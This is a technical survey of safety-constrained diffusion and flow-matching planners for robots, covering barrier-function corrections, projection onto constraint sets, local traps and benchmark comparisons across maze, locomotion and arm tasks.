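At (−0.1, 0.1) the gradient is only (−0.2, 0.2), with a squared length of 0.08, and the condition requires ∇b · ν ≥ 0.99. The smallest ν that satisfies this is (−2.475, 2.475), which moves the waypoint to (−2.575, 2.575). The table shows the results of the same step for the five inside waypoints on the left half of the plan.

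| Waypoint | Moves to | b afterwards | Distance to the next waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 0.1) | (−1.004, 0.112) | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| (−0.7, 0.1) | (−1.057, 0.151) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| (−0.5, 0.1) | (−1.221, 0.244) | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | (−1.665, 0.555) | 2.08 | 2.22 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−2.575, 2.575) | 12.26 | 5.15 |

The right half shows the opposite problem. Every waypoint is now safe, but the plan doubles back and then requires a jump of 5.15 from a robot that can travel only 0.25.

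This step is a projection in disguise. Let q = p + Δν be the waypoint after the step. When εΔ = 1, multiplying the condition by Δ turns it into

b(p) + ∇b(p) · (q − p) ≥ γ

The left-hand side is the tangent approximation to b at q. Keeping ν close to ν_model is the same as keeping q close to the point the network proposed, so the sampler replaces that point with the nearest one that satisfies the linearised constraint. Near the centre the tangent is almost flat, so the waypoint has to move a long way before the approximation reaches γ.

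A smaller εΔ moves the waypoint more gradually. With εΔ = 0.1, the waypoint at (−0.1, 0.1) moves only 0.35, to about (−0.35, 0.35). The gradient there is three and a half times as large, and later steps move the waypoint the rest of the way. The theorem assumes steps short enough to count as continuous, but the maze settings match the case εΔ = 1 if each of the 256 steps counts as one unit.

Long steps don't compromise safety at the disc, because b = x² + y² − 1 is convex and so never lies below its tangent, but they can elsewhere. Suppose the robot must stay inside a round room of radius 1, with b = 1 − x² − y². A waypoint on the wall that moves 0.1 along the tangent exactly satisfies the condition with γ = 0, yet it ends 1.005 from the centre, outside the room. The margin γ can absorb small errors of this kind.

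### Waypoints stuck on the boundary

Xiao and colleagues describe a side effect they call a local trap. A plan has a local trap if a waypoint lies on the boundary, b = 0, and is farther than a threshold δ from the preceding waypoint.

Traps arise because the barrier condition applies from the start of sampling, when positions are still mostly noise. Suppose that noise puts one waypoint above the disc and its neighbour below, and that denoising then favours a route above. Without the condition, the lower waypoint would pass through the disc during denoising, which is harmless because only the finished plan is executed. With the condition, a waypoint that is already safe must stay safe at every later step. The program removes the part of the network's upward update that points into the disc, so the waypoint can stop against the lower edge while its neighbours keep moving.

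A related trap appears in the straight plan even with small steps. If the network keeps pulling each waypoint back to its place on the line, the waypoint settles at the point on the disc's edge nearest to that place. The waypoints that belong at (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) settle near (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), 1.41 apart. The pull on each waypoint points straight at the disc's centre, so once the inward part is cancelled, no pull remains to move it along the edge.

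The form of SafeDiffuser described so far is the robust variant, which applies the full condition at every step. Xiao and colleagues recommend it when all obstacles are convex and any overlapping ones combine into a convex shape, because, they argue, such obstacles contain no traps. The disc is convex, so the example above suggests that this rule is too broad. It may hold for a single point that slides around an obstacle, but a plan is a chain of points, and two neighbours can slide in opposite directions.

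### Postponing the constraint

Two other variants let the waypoints move more freely early on and apply the full constraint only near the end.

The relaxed variant adds a slack term:

∇b · ν + ε(b − γ) + w(i) · ξ ≥ 0

The program minimises over both ν and the slack ξ, with ξ² added to the objective. Xiao and colleagues write the slack term in the constraint with a minus sign, which makes no difference because ξ can take either sign. The weight w(i) falls to zero before sampling ends. From then on the condition is hard again, so the exponential argument applies to the remaining steps.

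In the maze, w was 100 down to step 10 and zero afterwards. With w at 100 the constraint is very loose, and at (−0.7, 0.1) the solution with slack moves the waypoint by 0.00007 instead of 0.36. The sampler therefore runs almost unconstrained for more than 240 of its 256 steps and corrects the plan in the last ten or so.

The time-varying variant changes the obstacle instead. It requires b(p) ≥ σ(i), where σ starts low enough for every noisy waypoint to count as safe and rises to zero at the end. The program then enforces

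∇b · ν − dσ/du + α(b − σ) ≥ 0

so b has to keep up with the rising threshold. For the disc, this amounts to an obstacle that starts as a point and grows to full size. With the maze settings, the disc would have a radius of 0.08 at step 10, 0.71 at step 5 and almost 1 at step 0. The growth comes as late as the tightening in the relaxed variant.

The final radius is 0.997 rather than 1 because Xiao and colleagues chose a sigmoid, which only approaches its limit. The theorem requires a final radius of 1, so strictly speaking b could still be violated by 0.007, though no violation occurred in the experiment.

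### The maze experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested the three variants in a large Maze2D layout, with plans of 384 waypoints and random starts and destinations. They added two obstacles in places that the training demonstrations passed straight through. One was an ellipse (the disc in the example is a special case), and the other was a super-ellipse, a box with rounded corners whose formula uses fourth powers. For both, b is −1 at the centre and 0 on the edge.

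The table gives the worst value of b over 100 runs and the average score. The trap rate is the share of plans with at least one trapped waypoint. "Closed form" marks the versions that replace the numerical solver with a formula. Truncation moves a waypoint that violates the constraint to the edge of the obstacle.

| Planner | Worst b, ellipse | Worst b, super-ellipse | Score | Seconds per denoising step | Trap rate |
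|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | 0.006 | not given |
| Truncation | −0.0000001 | −0.759 | 1.577 | 0.024 | not given |
| Classifier guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.384 | 0.053 | not given |
| Robust | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.519 | 0.106 | 100% |
| Robust, closed form | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.536 | 0.007 | 100% |
| Relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.557 | 0.107 | 46% |
| Relaxed, closed form | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.544 | 0.007 | 36% |
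| Relaxed, last 10 steps only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.527 | 0.011 | 39% |
| Time-varying | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.543 | 0.107 | 47% |
| Time-varying, closed form | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.588 | 0.007 | 48% |

Diffuser's worst waypoint was almost at the centre of the ellipse. With guidance, the worst waypoint was still less than halfway from the centre to the edge. The minimum over 100 runs is a strict measure because a single bad waypoint decides it, but it suits a method meant to prevent all violations. Every SafeDiffuser variant passed this test.

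Guidance also cut the score by three quarters, while the barrier variants stayed within 0.08 of Diffuser. The barrier variants' scores had standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.33, so the small differences among them mean little. Safe waypoints are easy to get if the plan doesn't have to be usable. The invariant neural ODE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, kept every waypoint out of both obstacles but scored −0.025 because the robot could not use its plans.

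The closed-form solution removes most of the added computation time. Over 256 steps, the numerical solver takes about 27 seconds per plan and the closed-form solution takes about 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 for plain Diffuser.

Every plan from the robust variant contained at least two trapped waypoints. Between 36% and 48% of plans from the other two variants had one, and 8% to 21% had two or more, although Xiao and colleagues list both variants as free of local traps. Postponing the constraint therefore reduces traps but does not eliminate them.

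The score hardly reflects the traps. Maze2D rewards the robot for being within 0.5 units of its target, with no direct penalty for a jump in the plan or a path through one of the added obstacles. A controller that moves straight across a jump can still earn the reward.

Xiao and colleagues ran two further tests of how many sampling steps need the constraint. When the sampler applied it only in the last step, the plan could still violate it. At least three steps were needed, and they used ten as a margin of safety. Applying the constraint only in the last ten steps gave about the same trap rate as the full relaxed variant, which is expected if the relaxed variant does almost nothing before then.

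### Walking robots and a robot arm

The other experiments used only the robust variant. In two simulated locomotion tasks, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to keep their heads below a roof. The simple constraint limits the head's height z. The complex one limits z + φv, where v is the head's vertical speed and φ is a positive constant, so a faster jump must leave more room below the roof.

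| Task and planner | Worst b, height | Worst b, height and speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Diffuser | −9.375 | −4.891 | 0.346 |
| Walker, guidance | −0.575 | −0.326 | 0.208 |
| Walker, robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.312 |
| Hopper, Diffuser | −2.180 | −1.862 | 0.455 |
| Hopper, guidance | −0.894 | −0.524 | 0.478 |
| Hopper, robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.430 |

Truncation can cap the height, but it has no obvious way to enforce the combined limit on height and speed, because one could lower either or both. The barrier condition requires only the limit's derivative. Guidance did better here than in the maze and slightly raised the hopper's score, though its worst plans still exceeded the roof height.

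The third task used a seven-jointed arm with limits on its joint angles. Diffuser violated the simple limit by up to 0.057 and earned a reward of 0.650. The robust variant kept a margin of at least 0.072 and earned 0.925. Xiao and colleagues suggest that respecting the limits improves the reward by preventing collisions in the simulator. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the closed-form version, which applies the same condition, earned 0.800, the same reward as guidance, which violated the limits.

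### What the theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that every waypoint satisfies b ≥ 0 when denoising ends. This meets the first of the four requirements for a plan and its execution, that the states be safe. The condition includes neither an equation of motion nor a bound on the actions, both of which Huang and colleagues' SAD-Flower later added.

A straight line between two safe waypoints can be unsafe. Two waypoints 0.25 apart, each with b = 0.01 (the margin used in the maze), have a midpoint where b = −0.006, just inside the disc. For the trapped pair near (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), the midpoint has b = −0.5. Xiao and colleagues leave motion between waypoints to a lower-level controller that applies its own barrier functions to the robot's real dynamics.

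If the array also contains actions, the correction can make them inconsistent with the positions, because an obstacle constraint changes only the positions. The network may restore consistency in later denoising steps, but no such steps follow the last correction.

The worst values in the tables may also describe either plans or rollouts. The definition takes the minimum of b(x(t)) from the start to "the final time of each run", which suggests execution, and the scores do come from closed-loop control. But the worst values seem to be properties of plans. The robust variant's is exactly the margin γ on both obstacles, the value toward which the condition steers an unsafe waypoint. Truncation's on the ellipse is −1.192 × 10⁻⁷, the rounding unit of single-precision arithmetic, and a simulated robot with mass and momentum would be unlikely to follow its plan that closely. The tables are therefore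 good evidence that the theorem holds in practice for waypoints, but weak evidence about collisions during execution. Xiao and colleagues listed a "gap between planning and control" among the limitations of the 2023 version.

### Barrier functions for flow matching

The same idea carries over to flow matching. SafeFlow, the method of Dai and colleagues, adds the smallest correction to the learned velocity that satisfies

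∇b · ν + φ · b ≥ 0

where ν is now the total velocity of a waypoint. The gain φ is a constant while b ≥ 0. For an unsafe waypoint it grows without limit as t approaches 1, and its integral is infinite. One function that meets these requirements is φ = 1/(1 − t). The amount by which b falls below zero then shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − t, so half of it may remain halfway through sampling and none at the end. No margin is necessary in exact arithmetic. In a sampler with finite steps, φΔ equals 1 in the last step for this choice, so that step is again a projection onto the linearised constraint.

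The formal definition is a little odd because it includes the plan's safety at t = 1 among the properties b must have, which is also the theorem's conclusion. The growing gain implies safety at t = 1 even without that assumption, provided that the program has a solution at every step.

Dai and colleagues ran 1,000 trials each of a planar navigation task and an arm task with obstacles absent from the training data. They also applied their barrier to a diffusion planner.

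| Planner | Safe plans, navigation | Safe plans, arm |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 10.58% | 10.03% |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 5.42% | 68.22% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 9.38% | 39.28% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 15.51% | 69.31% |
| CoBL-Diffusion | 2.40% | 23.21% |
| Diffuser with the SafeFlow barrier | 100% | 100% |
| Flow matching | 10.96% | 13.98% |
| SafeFlow | 100% | 100% |

In navigation, adding the barrier increased the flow-matching planner's time per plan from 0.26 to 0.38 seconds. The SafeDiffuser variants took 28 to 33 seconds, which suggests that the comparison ran them with the slow numerical solver.

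Dai and colleagues' figures for SafeDiffuser are hard to reconcile with the maze experiment, where no waypoint violated the constraints in 100 runs. In their tests, the robust variant did worse at navigation than Diffuser without any correction. They attribute this to the randomness of diffusion and the conventional barrier condition, but randomness cannot be the main reason, since their own barrier reached 100% on a diffusion model. The gain is a more likely cause. If ε times the total diffusion time were 1 instead of 256, up to 37% of each shortfall could remain at the end, and a margin of 0.01 would no longer satisfy the theorem. Whatever the cause, the results show that SafeDiffuser's guarantee depends on settings that another group can get wrong, while a gain that grows without limit leaves fewer settings to choose.

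A different answer to local traps comes from Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*. They argue that constraining half-finished plans is pointless because the robot never executes them, and that doing so repeatedly distorts what the model has learned. Their planner works in two phases:

1. It integrates the flow from noise to a complete plan, usually in a single step, without any constraint.
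2. Starting from that plan, it integrates the velocity α(1 − t) · v(τ, t) from t = 0 to t = 1, with α now a constant, and enforces a barrier condition on every waypoint. The factor 1 − t makes the network's pull fade out.

The barrier condition in the second phase is

∇b · ν + ε · sgn(b − δ) · |b − δ|^ρ ≥ 0, with 0 < ρ < 1

where δ is now a safety margin like γ. A slack term relaxes the condition until a time t_w. The power ρ changes the exponential decay into one that finishes. For a shortfall V = δ − b, the quantity V^(1−ρ) falls at a rate of at least ε(1 − ρ), so the waypoint reaches the margin no later than

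t_w + V^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ))

with V measured at t_w. For the waypoint at (−0.1, 0.1), with δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, the second term is 1.99/ε. If the slack disappears at t = 0.5, a gain of 4 is just enough to finish before t = 1.

Yang and colleagues also widen the definition of a local trap to include any jump above a threshold, whether or not the waypoint lies on the boundary. The waypoint at (−2.575, 2.575) is trapped by their definition but not by Xiao's, because its b is 12.26, which puts it off the boundary.

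They report faster, smoother and safer paths than diffusion and flow-matching planners in maze, locomotion and arm tasks. The proof covers only the safety of the waypoints. If the first phase returns the straight plan through the disc, the barrier in the second phase still pushes the two middle waypoints to opposite sides, and only the network's fading pull can bring them back together. The method also assumes the robot's dynamics are unknown, so its certificate, like SafeDiffuser's, covers the plan but not the robot's execution of it.

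### Several robots at once

*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends the robust, relaxed and time-varying variants to groups of robots. It uses a barrier for each robot and each wall, plus one for each pair of robots that keeps them at least 0.25 apart. In the centralised version, one program handles all the barriers together. In the decentralised version, each robot solves its own program using predictions of its neighbours' positions, with an extra margin proportional to the possible prediction error.

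By default, the method saves computation by enforcing the constraints only at the first waypoint and relying on the plan's smoothness to keep later waypoints safe. A safety filter then applies the same constraints to each action before execution. Ravish and colleagues state a theorem that the first waypoint ends up safe with probability 1, and that the whole plan does too under further conditions. The theorem assumes small denoising steps and an optimization problem that always has a solution or can relax its constraints until one exists.

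The experiments used groups of two, four and eight robots in a maze of 36 rooms with narrow doors. The table shows violations per episode of 700 time steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Robots | Centralised | Same planner without barriers | Decentralised | Same planner without barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 23.66 | 16 | 22.66 |
| 4 | 11.33 | 42.66 | 45 | 73.66 |
| 8 | 40 | 87.33 | 70.66 | 88.66 |

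The centralised version removes between 54% and 73% of the violations, and the decentralised one between 20% and 39%. All the robots reached their goals in every setting. Ravish and colleagues explain that some violations are soft, meaning that a robot passed close to a wall without touching it. Soft violations still breach the constraint that the planner was supposed to enforce, because their clearance is below 0.09 and the constraint requires 0.11. The counts are from the robots' actual motion, after the safety filter, and they rise with the number of robots that have to fit through the doors.

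## How does projection onto the constraints work, and at which denoising steps?

Projection replaces a sample with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. SafeDiffuser's barrier step only approximates this, because it moves a waypoint to the nearest point allowed by a linear approximation of the barrier function b, while a true projection uses the constraints themselves. How well projection works depends on the shape of the safe set and on which denoising steps include it.

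### The nearest safe plan

Let C be the set of all plans that satisfy the constraints. The projection of a plan τ is

Π(τ) = the plan y in C that minimises ‖y − τ‖²

Projection leaves a plan already in C unchanged. The squared distance is a sum over waypoints, so if each constraint concerns only one waypoint, the solver can project the waypoints one at a time. A waypoint p inside the disc moves to p/‖p‖, the closest point on the edge. The waypoint at (−0.1, 0.1) therefore moves to (−0.71, 0.71), without the overshoot of the barrier step. But its neighbour moves to (0.71, 0.71), which leaves a gap of 1.41 between them, the same as in the local trap.

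*Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) also constrains the line segments between waypoints. Every segment must stay at least one radius away from the centre of each circular obstacle, and other shapes are built from circles. Under this rule, the two middle waypoints, considered on their own, move to (−0.1, 1) and (0.1, 1), only 0.2 apart. The rule also excludes plans that cut through the disc between two safe waypoints. It doesn't limit segment length, so plans can still make long jumps through free space.

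### What convexity provides

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Joint limits, speed limits and half-planes are convex. Every plan has exactly one nearest point in a closed convex set, called its projection, because if there were two, the point halfway between them would also be in the set and would be closer. Any solution that is best among its neighbours is also the best overall, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor one. Similar plans have similar projections, because projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points.

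The region outside an obstacle has none of these properties. If the obstacle is a unit disc centred at the origin, the points (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01) are 0.02 apart, but their projections onto the disc's edge are 2 apart. The centre has no unique projection because every point on the edge is equally close to it.

Projecting a whole plan is even harder. Suppose the start and goal are fixed on opposite sides of the disc and no segment may cross it. Plans that pass above the disc and plans that pass below it then form separate groups, because one cannot be gradually changed into the other without a collision. Each group has its own nearest plan. For the straight plan at y = 0.1, the upper one is closer, but a solver that starts from a plan below the disc will probably return the lower one. Christopher and colleagues use an interior-point solver, and Römer and colleagues use one that solves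 a series of quadratic approximations. Neither type is guaranteed to find the nearest plan when the set of safe plans is not convex, and either can stop without finding a safe plan.

### How guidance turns into projection

Guidance moves the mean of a denoising step from μ to μ + σ²∇ log p(safe | τ). A hard constraint gives this formula no useful gradient, so Römer and colleagues choose a probability that falls off smoothly with the distance d(τ) between the plan and a convex set C:

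p(safe | τ) ∝ exp(−d(τ)² / (2σ²))

The gradient of ½d² is τ − Π(τ), because the distance grows fastest directly away from the nearest point. Hence

σ² ∇ log p(safe | μ) = Π(μ) − μ

and the guided mean is μ + Π(μ) − μ = Π(μ). Projection is therefore guidance with a squared-distance cost and a weight λ of exactly 1/(2σ²). This choice removes two of the problems with guidance on the disc. Each waypoint gets a push proportional to the distance it has to move, so one weight brings shallow and deep waypoints to the boundary together. The weight also rises as σ shrinks, so the guidance does not fade towards the end.

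The result depends on the first-order expansion behind the guidance formula, which is inaccurate here. For a waypoint whose mean μ lies many σ on the wrong side of a flat boundary, multiplying the two densities exactly gives a Gaussian centred halfway between μ and Π(μ). The expansion puts the centre at Π(μ), doubling the shift, because it ignores that the push weakens as the waypoint approaches the boundary. The derivation gives a good reason to project, but it does not show that a projected sampler draws safe plans with the right probabilities.

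It also does not make the samples safe. A sampler that projects the mean and then adds noise starts from the boundary, and with a flat boundary half of the draws land on the wrong side. If ten waypoints sit on such a boundary, all ten stay safe about once in a thousand draws. Römer and colleagues therefore add the noise first and project afterwards:

τᵢ₋₁ = Π(μ + σz)

Projecting after adding the noise puts every sample, including the intermediate ones, in the constraint set C, provided that the solver succeeds. Projecting before adding the noise also produces a safe finished plan in the standard sampler, but only because that sampler adds no noise at the last step.

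### Four places to project

With N denoising steps, designers have four main options.

| What the sampler projects | Projections per plan | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The finished plan | 1 | The network cannot repair any damage |
| The noisy sample, at every step | N or more | The constraint has little meaning for noise |
| The noisy sample, at low noise only | A few | Few steps remain for repairs |
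| The clean estimate, followed by new noise | N or more | Early estimates are unreliable |

Projecting only the finished plan is the cheapest option. Römer and colleagues point out that the result may no longer be dynamically feasible and may no longer reach the goal, since the projection knows nothing about the task. The opposite extreme is the method of Christopher and colleagues, Projected Diffusion Models. Their sampler uses Langevin dynamics, which climbs the gradient of the log-probability while adding noise. With s for the network's estimate of that gradient and γ for the step size, each update is

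τ ← Π(τ + γs + √(2γ) · z)

The sampler runs 100 such updates at each of 10 noise levels. The solver can start each time from its previous solution, and the updates shrink as the noise falls, so the late corrections are small. This helps a solver that can only search locally. However, the proof of feasibility covers only convex sets.

Christopher and colleagues tested their method on two maps with obstacles that were absent during training. Every plan succeeded, compared with 77.1% and 53.3% for MPD, the guided planner that *CAPE* found to be very sensitive to its weight. MPD was given the obstacle positions as an input. Path lengths were similar, but Christopher and colleagues' method took 383.4 seconds per plan on average, compared with 0.56 seconds for MPD. They had not optimised the projections, which ran on two CPU cores instead of the GPUs. Römer and colleagues' planner projects at all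 20 of its denoising steps and takes only about 80 milliseconds per action, but it generates just four plans of eight time steps each.

The comparison with a single correction at the end is only limited evidence that one projection is not enough. Passing MPD's plans to an optimisation solver took 106 seconds per plan and gave the same success rates and path lengths as MPD alone, to the last printed digit, so the solver apparently changed nothing. This shows only that the solver could not repair those particular plans. In Römer and colleagues' robot-arm simulation, one final projection that included the dynamics and a safety margin succeeded in 96% of runs, against 98% for repeated projection.

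Projecting noisy samples can move waypoints that need no correction. At ᾱᵢ = 0.01, the noisy version of a waypoint that belongs at (3, 0) is centred on (0.3, 0), inside the disc, so the projection will often move it even though the finished waypoint would be nowhere near the obstacle. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that projecting perturbed samples makes them diverge from the learned distribution. They also report much worse results with a network trained on the usual diffusion objective, including unusable images of material structures, and attribute this to a poorer match between that objective and gradient-based sampling. The standard formulation also shrinks the plan towards zero, which may contribute.

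Starting the projections later avoids the noisiest samples and saves computation, and Christopher and colleagues suggest it where speed matters. They compare projecting at every step with PhysDiff, which corrects generated human motion with a physics simulator at a few scheduled steps. PhysDiff's best schedules still left feet above or below the floor. Projecting at every step eliminated these errors but produced motion less similar to the training data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because PhysDiff's simulator imitates recorded motion instead of finding the nearest valid pose. SafeDiffuser's maze experiment, where correcting the last ten steps was enough, is better evidence for starting late.

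### Correcting the clean estimate and adding noise again

The fourth option applies the constraint to the array for which it has a meaning. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, proceed as follows at each noise level i:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step to reach τᵢ.
2. Starting from τᵢ, search for a noisy array τ* whose clean estimate τ̂₀(τ*) violates the constraints as little as possible.
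3. Add fresh noise to that clean estimate: τᵢ = √ᾱᵢ · τ̂₀(τ*) + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then move to the next noise level.

The third step adds fresh noise to the corrected clean estimate using the corruption formula from training, because the network at level i was trained on arrays with a certain amount of noise and the corrected estimate has none. The standard update would instead mix the corrected estimate with the old noisy array, which still carries the uncorrected positions. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe add that without fresh noise the correction is a deterministic map, and repeating it makes the samples collapse onto its fixed points.

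A simpler version projects the clean estimate directly, without going back through the network. The finished plan is the last clean estimate, so it satisfies the constraints exactly whenever the solver succeeds. But nothing keeps the corrected estimate similar to the training data. In tests on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves, this version produced solutions with discontinuities. A plan gets a similar jump when projection moves its two middle waypoints to opposite sides of the disc.

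Searching over the noisy array makes such breaks less likely, because the network has learned how neighbouring values go together and spreads a local correction to them. However, every solver iteration requires a backward pass through the network. The constraint also holds only as closely as the optimiser can satisfy it with arrays the network can produce, so Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe count a sample as feasible when its violation is below a small tolerance. They tested the method on two-dimensional distributions, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and a global weather model, but not on robots.

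### Constrained Diffusers

A sampler can also pursue the constraints without solving a projection problem at each step. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, compare projection with two such alternatives. (This is not the group behind the Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner.) They write each constraint as g(τ) ≤ 0, so that for a waypoint and the disc g = 1 − x² − y². The goal is the distribution q that is closest to the learned distribution p and satisfies the constraint on average:

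minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E[g(τ)] ≤ 0

Constraining an average lets very safe plans compensate for unsafe ones, as cost budgets do. Zhang and colleagues note that replacing g with max(0, g) prevents this. Where they need a smooth function, they propose g/(1 + e^(−g)), but this can fall to −0.28 for safe plans, so they can still partly offset unsafe ones. For example, a waypoint 1.51 from the disc's centre in one plan can offset a waypoint 0.77 from the centre, well inside the disc, in another.

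All three algorithms start from a Langevin step, with s for the gradient of the log-probability and β for the step size. The projected version is the familiar one:

τᵢ₋₁ = Π(τᵢ + (β/2) · s + √β · z)

The primal-dual version replaces the projection with a multiplier λ for each constraint:

τᵢ₋₁ = τᵢ + (β/2) · (s − λ∇g(τᵢ)) + √β · z
λ ← max(0, λ + η · g(τᵢ))

The multiplier λ is a guidance weight that rises while the plan violates the constraint and falls once the plan is safe. If every waypoint has its own constraint, waypoints that violate theirs more deeply get larger weights, which avoids the conflict over a shared weight. But the weight grows slowly. With η = 0.025, the value for the smaller maze, λ takes about 40 denoising steps to rise by 1 for a waypoint stuck at (0.1, 0.1). The experiments therefore add 64 to 200 denoising steps.

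The augmented Lagrangian version reacts faster by adding a quadratic penalty with coefficient ρ. Zhang and colleagues write it with a slack variable. Eliminating that variable leaves a single weight,

w = max(0, λ + ρ · E[g(τᵢ)])

which takes the place of λ in the update for τ and then becomes the new λ. The sampler multiplies ρ by a constant greater than 1 at each step, so a given violation produces an ever stronger push.

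These two methods provably converge to a local optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity, under assumptions that include an accurate network gradient, but actual sampling stops after a few hundred steps. Zhang and colleagues state that their method does not formally guarantee that every sample will satisfy the constraints.

#### Barrier conditions between waypoints

For execution, Zhang and colleagues replace the plain constraint with a discrete control barrier function h, which plays the role of b. Each pair of consecutive states must satisfy

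h(s(k+1)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(s(k)), with 0 < α ≤ 1

This condition applies over planning time, from one waypoint to the next, whereas SafeDiffuser's applies over diffusion time. With α = 1, it only requires the next state to be safe. Smaller values make the robot approach obstacles more slowly. From (−1.5, 0.1), where b = 1.26, α = 0.3 requires b ≥ 0.88 at the next waypoint, so on a straight line the robot may advance only to x = −1.37. However, the condition does not prevent jumps through the obstacle. The trapped waypoints near (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) both have b = 0, so a move from one to the other satisfies the condition for any α.

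The planner generates only states, and a separate network, the inverse dynamics model, infers the action that leads from the first state to the second. The robot executes that action, and the planner starts again. Zhang and colleagues assume no action limits.

#### Violations and run times

The maze task adds elliptical obstacles to the layout that SafeDiffuser also used. The hopper and the swimmer are simulated robots with a limit on the angular velocity of one joint. In the last task, a ball must avoid a moving ball whose current state is observable but whose dynamics are unknown. In the table, planned violations are totals of max(0, g), violation rates are measured during execution, and times are per denoising step.

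| Method | Planned, maze | Planned, hopper | Rate, hopper | Planned, swimmer | Rate, swimmer | Rate, ball | Seconds, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 12.40 | 2.55 | 4.82% | 8.38 | 1.30% | 37.7% | 0.0026 |
| Conditional Diffuser | 1.65 | 1.06 | 4.74% | 8.02 | 1.11% | 33.1% | 0.0027 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 0 | 0.97% | 21.9% | 0.9307 |
| Projected | 0 | 0 | 0.29% | 0 | 0.81% | 25.8% | 0.9305 |
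| Primal-dual | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.41% | 0.17 | 0.07% | 2.2% | 0.0027 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09% | 0.08 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 0.0031 |

The methods that solve an optimisation problem at each step removed every violation from the plans, and the other two removed at least 96%. But when the swimmer and ball plans were executed, those with small violations led to far fewer violations by the robot. Zhang and colleagues attribute the swimmer's result to plans that stay closer to the expert data, where the inverse dynamics model finds better actions. The hopper results are less clear because the violation rate for the primal-dual method has a standard error of 0.30 percentage points.

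The ball comparison also uses the best of three tested α values for each method, which was 0.3 for projection and 0.8 for the other two. When all three methods use α = 0.3, the advantage remains but is much smaller, with rates of 25.8% for projection, 10.4% for primal-dual and 9.3% for the augmented Lagrangian. The barrier condition cut SafeDiffuser's total violation during execution on the hopper from 1.13 to 0.28, but barely changed the primal-dual figure (0.46 to 0.43).

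The projected version had no violations in a simulated robot-hand task with 30 action dimensions, where the constraints applied directly to the executed actions. The other two versions had a violation rate of 2.9%, and Diffuser had a rate of 74%. One of the two constraints limited the arm's movement per step to a ball, which is a convex set.

Projection is slow mainly when no formula exists for the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For the hopper, a robot that needs a new plan for every action, one plan with 300 denoising steps takes about 280 seconds with projection and 0.8 seconds with the primal-dual method. Much of this gap comes from the general-purpose solver used for projection. In the ball task, where Zhang and colleagues used a formula for the projection, a step took 0.026 seconds, compared with 0.013 for primal-dual and 0.021 for the augmented Lagrangian.

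### Half-planes and a schedule for the corrections

*Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with an augmented Lagrangian, and the sampler determines when to project. The planner, MD-COAS, has no trained network. At each denoising step, it draws a batch of candidate action sequences, computes the states with a known dynamics model, and averages the candidates with weights that favour low cost. It uses this average as the clean estimate.

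The projection replaces the non-convex safe set with a convex one inside it. Let φ(q) be the signed distance from a position q to an obstacle, negative inside. Around the current position q̄ the planner requires

φ(q̄) + ∇φ(q̄) · (q − q̄) ≥ 0

which is a half-plane. If the obstacle is convex, the half-plane contains only safe points. For the waypoint at (−0.1, 0.1), its edge touches the disc at (−0.71, 0.71), the true nearest point. The barrier step's overshoot does not occur, because the gradient of the signed distance has length 1 even near the centre.

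A quadratic program then finds the smallest change to the actions that puts the positions into their half-planes, using a linear approximation of how the actions affect the positions. The planner recomputes the states with the dynamics model and may repeat the process.

The half-planes depend on the starting plan, and a bad one can exclude every good route. Suppose the program also includes the point robot's limit of 0.25 per move and fixes both ends of the straight plan. The two middle waypoints get half-planes that lean in opposite directions. To satisfy both and stay within 0.25 of each other, the waypoints would have to rise to about y = 1.29. The distance there from the start is 1.82, but the seven available moves cover at most 1.75. The program therefore has no solution, although a safe detour within the limit exists.

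MD-COAS adjusts how much it projects according to the 90th percentile of the violations in the batch, rather than projecting every candidate at every step. When this percentile rises, the planner projects a larger share of the candidates, runs more iterations and includes more obstacles, within a budget for average effort. It also uses the percentile to adjust the augmented Lagrangian, which lowers the weights of unsafe candidates without setting them to zero, because zero weights could leave no usable candidates in the batch on a crowded map.

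He et al. tested the planner on a robot arm with seven joints that had to pass between cylinders. The table shows the share of 100 plans that were safe and reached the goal. EB-MBD uses a soft barrier, and MDOC uses a projection based on barrier functions.

| Planner | Obstacle radius 0.03 | Radius 0.04 | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-MBD | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| MDOC | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| MD-COAS | 100% | 100% | 100% |

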